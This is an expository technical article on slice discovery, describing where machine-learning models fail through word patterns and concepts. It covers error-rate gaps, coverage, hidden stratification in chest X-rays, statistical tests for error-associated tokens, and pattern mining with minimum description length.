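# Describing where a model fails with words and concepts

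## What it means to describe a model's failures in words

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which it gives the right answer. Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One may make mistakes throughout the test set, while another makes most of its mistakes on one kind of input, such as photographs taken at night or questions that ask for a count. Mistakes concentrated in this way are called systematic. They matter more in practice because a person whose inputs are all of that kind gets much lower accuracy than the reported figure. They are also easier to fix, for example by collecting more training data of that kind, but developers first have to identify the kind. Describing failures in words means finding a short, readable condition, such as "questions containing *how* and *many*" or "chest X-rays without a drain",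 that picks out inputs on which the model does badly.

A model's average accuracy can hide its failures on particular conditions. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models on 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The best, MedGemma-4B, answered 69.8% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But it detected only 38% of collapsed lungs. For another condition, atelectasis, it detected 95% of the true cases and wrongly flagged about 68% of the X-rays that did not show it. Two other models detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. Those two scored barely above chance overall, so their poor performance was already visible in the average.

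### Slices, gaps and coverage

The raw material is a labelled evaluation set: *n* inputs, each with its correct answer and the answer the model gave. For input *i*, let $e_i = 1$ if the model was wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it was right. A *slice* is a group of inputs that share some property, and its error rate is the share of them that the model got wrong:

$$\text{err}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} e_i$$

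The *error-rate gap* is this figure minus the error rate on some comparison data *R*:

$$\text{gap}(S) = \text{err}(S) - \text{err}(R)$$

Researchers differ on what to use for *R*. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which *R* is the whole evaluation set and a slice counts as an *error slice* if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the slice with everything outside it, and in its experiments requires a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data, the gap from the whole set equals (1 − *p*) times the gap from the rest, so the two gaps are nearly equal for a small slice, but the first is half the second when the slice holds half the data.

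*Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the described slices $S_1, \dots, S_k$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i}$$

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 50 of the questions contain "how many", of which it gets 30 wrong. Those 50 questions form a slice with an error rate of 60%, a gap of 50 points from the overall 10%. The slice's coverage, its share of all errors, is 30%. Both gap and coverage are needed, because either is easy to maximise alone. A slice containing only one wrong answer has an error rate of 100% but covers 1% of the errors, and a slice containing every input covers all the errors but has a gap of zero. Even a large gap may mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can result from sloppy grouping, for instance when the model that assigns inputs to the slice makes mistakes.

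### When the metadata does not record the failure

The simplest slices come from metadata, the facts stored alongside each input. The X-ray collection that Kale and Bajwa used, ChestX-ray14, contains 112,120 images, each with the patient's age and sex, the direction of the exposure, and labels for the diseases present. Computing a separate error rate for women over sixty, or for each disease, takes a line of code. This method works only if the metadata records the property that matters.

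The chest drain is the standard example of one that did not, and Eyuboglu and colleagues use it to motivate their method. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues first measured it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), using a model trained to find 14 conditions in this same collection. One condition is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The drain is much easier to spot than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so a model can do well on most of these images by looking for it.

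The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's overall AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The second group matters most clinically, because those patients have not yet been treated and a collapsed lung can kill them.

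A radiologist found this slice by looking through the collapsed lungs that the model had missed and noticing that many had no drain. No metadata column would have revealed it, and a radiologist then had to mark every collapsed lung in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" before anyone could compute the figures above. Recording more properties in advance helps, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that such a list covers only the failures its author thought of and becomes outdated as new treatments appear.

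### Where error slices come from

From a survey of published failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues draw three common sources: rare inputs, misleading correlations and wrong labels.

A rare kind of input contributes little to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so a model can reach a low loss without learning to handle that input well. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector with a near-perfect AUC of 0.994 that found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical ones, which made up 13% of the cases. It also found only 90.0% of fractures that were hard to see. The researchers treat such subtle features as a separate source of error, which the three-part scheme leaves out. Rarity does not always lead to worse performance. In a set of limb X-rays, images showing metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet a model did better on them than on abnormal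 images in general, presumably because metal is easy to see.

The chest drain is a misleading correlation, meaning that the answer goes together with some other feature in the training data and the model learns that feature. The model then fails when one appears without the other, as in collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. Language models do something similar with sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. It still scored 93% when key words were swapped for their opposites, which ruins the meaning but keeps the grammar. The paper's most striking example, a model that answers "France" to the nonsense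 question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is less typical, because the same model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time when the pattern was filled with random words.

Wrong labels in the training data teach a model the wrong answer for some group of inputs, and wrong labels in the evaluation data cause right answers to be counted as errors. A slice built from those false errors mostly describes the annotators' mistakes, not the model's. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a careful relabelling of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, in which 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one ordinary classifier missed, and 61% among the 1,892 images that every one of 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels missed. Selecting a model's errors, the first step of any error description, therefore also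 selects wrong labels.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that wrong labels in language-model benchmarks follow recurring patterns. Some come from automatic rules that mark a response correct because it meets a formal requirement, even though a rejected response served the request better. Others are mistakes that a new benchmark copies from an older one. Patterns like these can easily produce a well-defined "error slice" that can be named.

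### Words and concepts

Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, the paper that introduced a pattern-finding method called PREMISE, explain their aim with five invented questions about pictures. The model gets the first three wrong and the last two right:

- How many ducks are in the picture? (wrong)
- What are the ducks eating? (wrong)
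- How many roosters are in the puddle? (wrong)
- Do you see ducks in the puddle? (right)
- Are there many ducks playing? (right)

The words "ducks", "how" and "many" each appear in two of the three errors, so we have to compare the errors with the correct answers to distinguish between them. The overall error rate here is 60%.

| Word pattern | Questions containing it | Of these, wrong | Error rate | Gap | Coverage |
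|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ducks" | 4 | 2 | 50% | −10 points | 67% |
| "many" | 3 | 2 | 67% | +7 points | 67% |
| "how" and "many" | 2 | 2 | 100% | +40 points | 67% |

"Ducks" is frequent among the errors because it is frequent everywhere, and questions containing it go slightly better than average. All three patterns have the same coverage, so coverage could not have told them apart. (On so few questions "how" alone does as well as the pair; in a real dataset it also opens questions that have nothing to do with quantity.)

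The pair suggests that the model cannot count, which already goes beyond the words in the input. "How" and "many" are words, but counting is a *concept*, a property that a person can name and that the input expresses, whether or not the name appears in it. Words and concepts overlap imperfectly. To collect counting questions from a large dataset, Trott, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering*, had to search for "number of", "amount of" and "count of" as well as "how many". They also had to remove questions that matched these phrases but didn't call for counting. Answering "What is the number of the bus?" requires reading a sign, and answering "How many people does the jet seat?" requires an estimate, since nobody can count the seats from outside.

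The words in a model's inputs hardly help to identify some failures. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it chose Montreal. When asked which way to go from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, it said south. Both answers are wrong, and both place the colder city further north. The two questions share the word "north", but so do many questions that the model may well answer correctly, and neither mentions climate. In the same paper's experiments on toxic comments, slices with a characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labelled examples to recognise, but recognition of slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", hardly improved with up to a thousand.

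### Three routes to a description

The most direct method is to have a program record which words each input contains, then look for words or combinations that turn up disproportionately in the errors. PREMISE works this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a real question-answering model, PREMISE returned "how" with "many", and "what" with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour". A text search can determine whether a question matches one of these patterns, without a second model. The approach also works on longer text. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces "right" and "wrong" with two sets of language-model outputs and searches for the words that distinguish them. But the approach requires text, and it captures only which words appear, not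 what they mean.

Images contain no words to count, so a natural starting point is a list of concepts, such as snow, night, or a partly hidden object. A tagger, usually another model, marks which concepts are present in each image, and a search then looks for concepts, or sets of them, with a high error rate. The resulting descriptions are readable from the start, but they can use only the concepts on the list, and they include any mistakes the tagger makes. The GH-ESD paper adds that separate tags describe relations poorly. For example, the tags "person", "bicycle" and "behind" do not record whether the person or the bicycle is behind the other.

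Cluster-first methods find groups of errors before describing them, so nobody has to foresee the failure. They turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. They then group nearby inputs into clusters, pick the clusters with many errors and look for a description. Domino does this last step by matching clusters to phrases. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried simple clustering on the collapsed-lung images, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error one. The clustering had largely separated the images by this hidden property without any information about it. The same procedure separated almost nothing on the limb X-rays. Clusters can also be hard to describe. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped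 X-rays by how their signal divides between coarse and fine detail. Performance varied more between these groups than between random ones of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much, but they could not readily trace the differences to anything visible or to the patients' characteristics.

### Association and cause

A description, however it was produced, states an association between a kind of input and a higher error rate, but not the cause. A model may make more errors on "how many" questions because it cannot count, because people tend to ask them about crowded pictures, or because annotators disagree about the count.

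A description of where a model fails can be correct without identifying the cause. Several groups had found that models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays perform differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. An earlier team had tested and rejected breast shadows as the explanation. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) compared the clusters on which a model did best and worst and found that they differed in their share of chest drains, which were also unevenly spread between men and women. The researchers then built a test set in which both sexes had drains equally often. The difference in performance, highly significant before (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Sex correctly described where performance differed, but drains accounted for most of the difference, and finding this out required a new test set built to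 check that hypothesis.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution: in most existing methods, the names usually come from an outside language model that has no connection to the workings of the model under study, so a description can fit the slice and still miss the reason for the errors. Its method avoids this by working only with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions. In such a model, one can change a single concept, say from "present" to "absent", and see whether the answer changes. Most models have no such layer, so a description of their failures in words remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

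## Finding single words that occur more often in errors

The simplest description of a model's failures is a single word. To find such words, a program splits each input into tokens and records which tokens appear, usually ignoring repeats, so a question containing "the" three times counts once for "the". For each token, it counts the right and wrong answers on inputs with and without that token. It then ranks the tokens by how strongly they are associated with errors and drops those whose excess of errors could easily be due to chance. The whole procedure needs only one pass through the data.

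A token can also be a short phrase. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which looked for telltale words in sentences about hospital patients, counted "multiple medical problems" as one token. In the invented example below, "how many" is also one token.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about pictures and gets 1,000 wrong. "How many" occurs in 200 of the questions, and the model gets 60 of those wrong. It therefore gets 940 of the other 9,800 questions wrong.

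| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "how many" | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Does not contain it | 940 | 8,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The error rate is 60/200 = 30% with the phrase and 940/9,800 ≈ 9.6% without it. Coverage is 60/1,000 = 6%. The odds ratio compares the odds of a wrong answer (the number wrong divided by the number right) in the two rows:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{60/140}{940/8860} = \frac{60 \times 8860}{140 \times 940} \approx 4.0$$

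The ratio of the two error rates is only 3.1, so this does not mean that errors are four times as likely. The odds ratio is useful because it stays about the same when an analyst keeps all the errors but only a random sample of the right answers, even though both error rates rise.

Many studies of language data use another measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI). For errors, PMI is the logarithm of p(word, wrong) / (p(word) × p(wrong)), which here is log₂(0.006 / (0.02 × 0.1)) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6. The 3 is the phrase's error rate divided by the overall error rate, so PMI ranks words in the same order as the error rate does.

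The other measures give different orders, as three more invented features show.

| Feature | Questions | Wrong | Error rate | Odds ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harbour" | 3 | 3 | 100% | infinite | 0.3% |
| "how many" | 200 | 60 | 30% | 4.0 | 6% |
| "left" | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 4.5 | 28% |
| "the" | 7,000 | 720 | 10.3% | 1.1 | 72% |

"Harbour" has the highest error rate and odds ratio, but both are based on only three questions. Without it, "how many" has the highest error rate, but "left" has the highest odds ratio because it accounts for so many errors that the error rate on questions without "left" is only 8%. "The" has the highest coverage, although the model does hardly worse on questions that contain it. It makes sense to set a minimum on one measure and sort by another, for example by requiring a gap of ten points and then sorting by coverage.

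### Fisher's exact test and multiple testing

If "how many" had nothing to do with errors, about 20 of its 200 questions would be wrong. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of getting 60 or more by luck. Imagine 10,000 cards, 1,000 of them marked "wrong", and deal 200 at random. The probability of exactly *k* wrong cards is

$$P(X=k) = \frac{\binom{1000}{k}\binom{9000}{200-k}}{\binom{10000}{200}}$$

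Adding this up from *k* = 60 to *k* = 200 gives p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The test uses no approximation, so it also works for rare words. For "harbour", p ≈ 0.001, and for "the", p ≈ 0.08.

A p-value of 0.001 is less convincing when the program has tested many words. If it tests 5,000 words that are all unrelated to errors and keeps those with p below 0.01, it will keep about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 of them. (The true number is a little lower, because counts are whole numbers and Fisher's test is conservative.) Each of the 50 will look like a discovery, and a reader can easily invent an explanation for it.

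The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each word needs a p-value below 0.05/5,000 = 10⁻⁵. "How many" passes easily and "harbour" fails. The correction is so strict that, with a large vocabulary, it misses many real but modest associations.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds among the words kept. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank *k* for which

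$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keep the first *k* words. With *q* = 5% and 5,000 words, the cutoff is 10⁻⁵ at rank 1, 2 × 10⁻⁵ at rank 2, and so on. If 40 words get through, about two of them should be false. "Harbour" would survive only if at least 100 words, itself included, had p-values that small. For a list that somebody will go on to check, this is usually the better bargain. Its guarantee does depend on how the tests are related, and words are related, since "how" and "many" tend to turn up in the same questions.

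Some researchers do not correct for multiple tests. Hedderich and colleagues use Fisher's test at p < 0.01 in PREMISE and remark that pattern mining has no suitable correction. They rely on a second criterion, minimum description length, to discard false positives.

The tests are also easy to undercount. *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022), a tool that finds error-prone words automatically, first trains a random forest (a set of small decision trees) to predict which documents the model gets wrong. It keeps only the words that were useful for that prediction, usually fewer than 500, and then computes a p-value for each remaining group of documents. Because it selects the words using the same errors it later tests, correcting for 500 tests would be too lenient. The correction would have to count the whole vocabulary, or the test would need fresh data.

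### Rare words and word forms

If a word occurs in only four questions, even four wrong answers give p ≈ 10⁻⁴, which is above the Bonferroni cutoff of 10⁻⁵. Five wrong answers out of five just meet the cutoff. An analyst can therefore drop every word that occurs in fewer than five questions before testing, to reduce the number of tests. This does not bias the result, because the filter doesn't depend on how often the model fails on a word.

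Published minimums vary widely. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* required five occurrences. *Spontaneous Speech Variables for Evaluating LLMs Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), which tested how well models predict features of pronunciation such as which words speakers shorten, required 50. Yuan and colleagues required a word to appear in 5% of the documents. In the invented example, that would be 500 questions, which rules out "how many" despite its 60 errors.

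Smoothing, which adds an imaginary count to every cell, can also help keep rare words from ranking too high. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) added 100 when they computed PMI between words and labels in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. This suits their data because the three labels are about equally common. When errors are rare, adding equal counts inflates the error rates of rare words. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers added, "harbour" has an error rate of 51% (103/203) and "how many" has 40% (160/400). The imaginary answers should have the same error rate as the real ones. With 10 wrong and 90 right answers added instead, "harbour" has an error rate of 13% and "how many" has 23%.

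A z-score can replace a fixed cutoff for rare words. It is the logarithm of the odds ratio divided by its standard error, which is large for rare words. With one half added to each cell, "harbour" scores about 2.7 and "how many" about 8.9. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a version of this score that works with word counts.

Dropping rare words from the analysis can hide errors that occur because a word is rare. One pattern that PREMISE found in the errors of a visual question-answering model was the placeholder for any word outside the model's vocabulary. Each of these words was too rare to stand out on its own, but they were counted together because the same placeholder replaced them all.

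The analyst must also decide which word forms to count together. If "color", "colour" and "colors" count as three words, the evidence is split among them and perhaps none passes the test. Reducing words to their stems merges "colors" with "color", but "colour" stays separate unless the analyst also supplies a list of spelling variants. Converting everything to lower case merges "How" with "how", but also "US" with "us". Language models' tokens are often fragments of words, which make poor descriptions. The pronunciation study handled this by taking a majority vote among the fragments of each word.

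### Length, class and source

A word can pass every statistical test and still only reflect some other property of the input, most often its length, because long inputs are more likely to contain almost any word. Suppose half of the 10,000 questions are short, with an error rate of 8%, and half are long, with an error rate of 12%. "The" occurs in 3,000 short questions, 240 of them wrong, and in 4,000 long ones, 480 of them wrong, which adds up to the 720 errors in the table above. Within each half, the error rate is the same with "the" as without it, so all of the excess comes from length. The excess was not significant in this dataset, but with ten times as many questions in the same proportions, p would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and "the" would pass the Bonferroni cutoff.

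A word can also occur more often in errors because it is common in a class (one of the possible correct answers) that the model gets wrong more often. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. If a model is worse at contradictions, these words will top the list of error words even if the model does no worse on contradictions that contain them than on other contradictions.

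Class differences can also hide a real problem. Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contains "nobody". The word occurs in 300 contradictions, of which the model gets 9 wrong, and in 30 entailments, of which it gets 18 wrong. The overall error rate for inputs with "nobody" is 27/330, or 8%, which looks better than average. The 60% error rate on entailments shows up only when we count errors separately for each class.

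Words that mark a source or topic are often the easiest to recognise. When Hedderich and colleagues ran a name-recognition model on a new collection of texts, the patterns in its errors included "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel". The collection contained Bible excerpts in which nobody had labelled the names, so the model was marked wrong even when it identified them correctly. Other patterns were codes for brackets, which were written differently in the training data and the new collection. Both kinds of pattern are weak evidence about how well the model recognises names.

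*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measured how much such grouping can distort a result. It studied a model's internal statistics, rather than words, to see which might predict how hard an input is. The inputs were in several African languages. Across all languages pooled, one statistic had a correlation of +0.296 with the outcome, which fell to +0.061 after controlling for language. Another statistic's correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127. Choosing between them by the pooled correlations would have kept the weaker predictor and discarded the stronger one.

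The remedy is to build the table separately for each length band, class or source and see whether the excess remains, or to include these properties in a regression alongside the word. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents* uses a simple variant, computing the z-score on two benchmarks and ranking each word by the lower of the two, so that a word peculiar to one benchmark does not rank highly. All of these methods work only for properties that someone has recorded.

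### Competency problems

Some words occur more often in errors because they happened to accompany one answer in the training data. Gururangan and colleagues showed how strong such links can be in SNLI, where people saw the first sentence of each pair and wrote the second. A simple classifier that read only the second sentence chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the first sentences described pictures of dogs. Models that read both sentences relied on the same clues. One correctly labeled 93.4% of the pairs that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% of those it got wrong.

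Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) generalised this in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, carries information about the label. Among all inputs containing a given word, every label is equally common. They argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and does not judge a review by that word alone.

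Their model of how bias enters is simple. Take two labels, and suppose a writer who has thought of a text with a given word and label 0 discards it with probability *r*. Of the texts with that word, the writer keeps a half with label 1 and (1 − *r*)/2 with label 0, so the share with label 1 is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For *r* = 0.1 this is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the random variation but not the bias, so larger datasets contain more words with a statistically significant link to a label.

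To find them, Gardner and colleagues compute for each word

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the word's *n* occurrences that have a given label and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, one third in SNLI. (With $p_0$ set to the overall error rate, the same formula serves for errors, and "how many" scores 9.4.) They applied a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01. By this rule, a word that occurs 100 times must go with one label about 57% of the time to count as biased, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A very large number of words crossed the line. The top two for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which a ranking by PMI would miss because their bias is slight.

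Slight biases still affected a model trained on SNLI. When its whole input was a single word, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so these figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

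Critics have mostly accepted the test but disputed the claim that every such correlation is spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both appear more often in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves a review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein concludes that distinguishing the two words requires knowledge of the task, because counts alone are not enough. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that words that affect the label without determining it are more common in language tasks than words that, like "pizza", don't affect it.

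*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that a model can still learn misleading patterns when no single word is linked to a label. For example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" might be labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn from.

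Later datasets reflect the concern. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), a multiple-choice benchmark about what characters think and feel, takes its wrong options from the same character's thoughts at other moments, because wrong answers written for the purpose can be easy to spot, for instance by being shorter. *SHELF* (2026) notes that some overlap between words and labels is normal, since a document about birds ought to contain "birds". Real documents named their own label about 6% of the time, which provides a baseline for interpreting the benchmark's rate of about three times that.

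It helps to look up each suspicious word in the training data. Yuan and colleagues describe a sentiment model that did badly on tweets containing "isis". The model had learned a strong link between the word and negative sentiment from the few training tweets that contained it, but several of the test tweets were neutral news reports.

### From a word to a tested hypothesis

Counting produces candidate words, but people still have to interpret them. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, reviewed ten papers with error analyses to see how researchers usually did this. For each paper, the researchers had read between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total, and sorted them by hand. Errudite, an interactive tool, instead lets the user write an exact query, apply it to the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right, and then edit the inputs to see whether the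 model's answer changes.

Exact queries matter because people interpret the same words differently. Ten practitioners tried to reproduce a published paper's error group, "imprecise answer boundaries". They were confident that they had matched its definition, but one of their error groups contained 13.8% of the model's errors and another contained 45.2%.

The tool's main example is BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of the ten participants suspected that BiDAF makes mistakes when the paragraph contains another name of the right type, such as a second person when the question begins with "who". BiDAF was right more often on questions with such a distractor (79%) than on all questions (68%). The suspicion had seemed correct because the tool found 192 errors that fitted it, 5.7% of all errors.

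Wu and colleagues then replaced the distracting name with a meaningless symbol in all 192 cases. BiDAF gave the right answer in 91, gave a different wrong answer in 56, and selected the same place again, including the symbol, in 45. Distractors therefore seem to cause some individual errors without making errors more common overall. The 91 corrected answers probably overstate the distractors' effect, because removing a model's wrong answer pushes it toward another one, whatever caused the first mistake.

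Errudite also suggests queries. It ranks each one by the error rate of the group it matches, divided by the distance between that group's share of the data and 50%. This hardly penalises rare words. In the invented example, "harbour" would score 2.0 and "how many" 0.6, so the ranking is better for suggesting ideas than for judging them.

Users of Errudite have to supply the hypothesis, and iSEA was later built partly so that they would not have to. In one demonstration, Yuan and colleagues used a model trained on government texts, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 72% on travel texts. The top word in the errors was "island", which appeared in only 15 training examples. In one error, the model seemed to lack the information that the island of Milos is outside Africa. In another, it failed to connect a "financial center" with banks, although "financial" occurred more than 1,000 times in its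 training data. Reading the errors showed that the word "island" itself was not the cause.

Even a well-supported phrase can be too broad. Wu and colleagues compared two visual question-answering models, one of which had an added component for counting. The counting component raised accuracy from 38% to 49% on questions where a noun follows "how many", but by only three percentage points where an adjective follows, as in "how many brownish". Questions with a noun were 14 times as common, so a single figure for "how many" would have hidden the difference.

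## Finding combinations of words that occur in errors

In the invented example of 10,000 questions, "how many" was a single token only because somebody had joined the two words in advance. A program that splits questions at the spaces treats "how" and "many" as separate tokens. Suppose the model answers 116 of the 900 questions containing "how" wrongly, and 72 of the 350 containing "many". Those error rates are 13% and 21%, while the rate for the 200 questions containing both words is 30%. For questions with only one of the two words, it is 8%, slightly better than the overall 10%. A list of single words would show "how" and "many" as separate entries with somewhat high error rates, and neither word alone would suggest to a reader that the problem involves counting.

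Testing every combination would find the pair, but a vocabulary of 5,000 words yields 12.5 million pairs and 20.8 billion triples. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, count over 1.3 million possible rules of up to three conditions for a dataset with just 100 features of two values each.

Most of the significant results would also repeat each other. If "how" and "many" pass a test, then "how", "many" and "are" probably pass too, and so do "how", "many" and "people". All of these describe the same errors. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) lists this redundancy as one of the main problems of subgroup discovery, the branch of data mining that looks for groups with unusual outcomes. Subgroup discovery usually returns the *k* highest-scoring groups, so even with *k* = 100, the whole list may consist of variants of a few groups.

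Divisi, an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, includes a score that penalises rules with unnecessary words. It divides a rule's error rate by the highest error rate of any shorter rule contained in it. For "how" with "many" the result is 30/20.6, or about 1.5, so both words contribute. If adding "are" raised the error rate only to 31%, the longer rule would score 1.03. But the score is calculated for each rule separately, so it doesn't show whether two rules cover the same errors. PREMISE, the method of Hedderich and colleagues, instead scores a whole set of patterns at once.

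### Joining words by "and" and by "exactly one of"

A PREMISE pattern is a list of slots joined by "and". Each slot holds either one word or several alternatives, exactly one of which must be present. For example, a pattern with two slots could require "what" and exactly one of "color", "colors" or "colour". Listing alternatives in one slot combines the evidence for spelling variants.

PREMISE takes its alternatives from existing word embeddings trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For each word, it looks up the five nearest neighbours and tries the word with its nearest neighbour, then with the nearest two, and so on. It accepts only neighbours that are fairly close and that rarely occur in the same input as the word.

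Neighbours in an embedding are related words, but often not synonyms. The neighbours of "color" include "purple" and "gray", and those of "say" are "know", "think", "tell", "mean" and "want". PREMISE found a pattern consisting of "what", "does" and one of "say", "like", "think", "know" or "want". The paper illustrates it with "what does the sign say" and lists reading signs among the model's weaknesses. But the same pattern matches a question about what a man wants, which requires a different skill. A person therefore has to check the error rate for each alternative word before naming the pattern.

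### Minimum description length

To choose among sets of patterns, PREMISE uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates the idea with a string that repeats "baobab" a thousand times. A one-line program can print it. If the same letters came in random order, the program would have to contain the entire string. A regularity is worth reporting if it shortens the description by more than it takes to state the regularity:

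$$\text{total length} = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

Here *M* is the model, in this case a set of patterns, *D* is the data, and *L* is a length in bits.

A hypothetical sender has to tell a receiver which words each question contains. The receiver already knows which questions the model got wrong. Only the message lengths matter, so nothing is actually sent.

Take "how many" as one feature again, present in 200 of the 10,000 questions. The sender can number all the ways of choosing 200 questions out of 10,000 and send the number of the right one, which takes

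$$\log_2\binom{10000}{200} \approx 1409.3 \text{ bits}$$

The sender can also treat the 1,000 wrong answers and the 9,000 right ones separately. The feature occurs in 60 of the former and 140 of the latter, so the message takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{60} + \log_2\binom{9000}{140} \approx 323.2 + 1036.4 = 1359.6 \text{ bits}$$

The saving is about 50 bits. Written as a single logarithm, it is

$$\log_2\frac{\binom{10000}{200}}{\binom{1000}{60}\binom{9000}{140}} = -\log_2 P(X=60)$$

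where *P*(*X* = 60) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ is the hypergeometric probability from the card example in the previous section. Fisher's p-value, which also covers more than 60 errors, was 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a single feature, then, the saving is nearly the same thing as Fisher's p-value on a logarithmic scale.

### The cost of a pattern

No probability is greater than one, so separating right from wrong answers never lengthens the message. Even a word that occurs in 200 questions with exactly the expected 20 errors saves about 3 bits. If patterns were free, PREMISE would accept every word in the vocabulary. Each one therefore adds to the length of the model. For a pattern with *c* slots, where slot *j* holds $w_j$ alternative words, the added length in this example is

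$$L_{\mathbb N}(c) + L_{pc}(1000) + L_{pc}(9000) + \sum_{j=1}^{c}\left[\log_2\binom{5000}{w_j} + L_{pc}(5000)\right]$$

The first term states the number of slots, and the binomial coefficient identifies the words in a slot. $L_{pc}(n)$ is a surcharge for not knowing a frequency in advance, roughly ½ log₂(π*n*/2) bits. For a single word the formula gives about 33 bits, including one bit for lengthening the list of patterns. Each further slot with one word adds about 19 bits. The four features from the previous section then come out as follows:

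| Feature | Questions | Wrong | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harbour" | 3 | 3 | 10 bits | −23 bits |
| "the" | 7,000 | 720 | 7 bits | −26 bits |
| "how many" | 200 | 60 | 50 bits | +17 bits |
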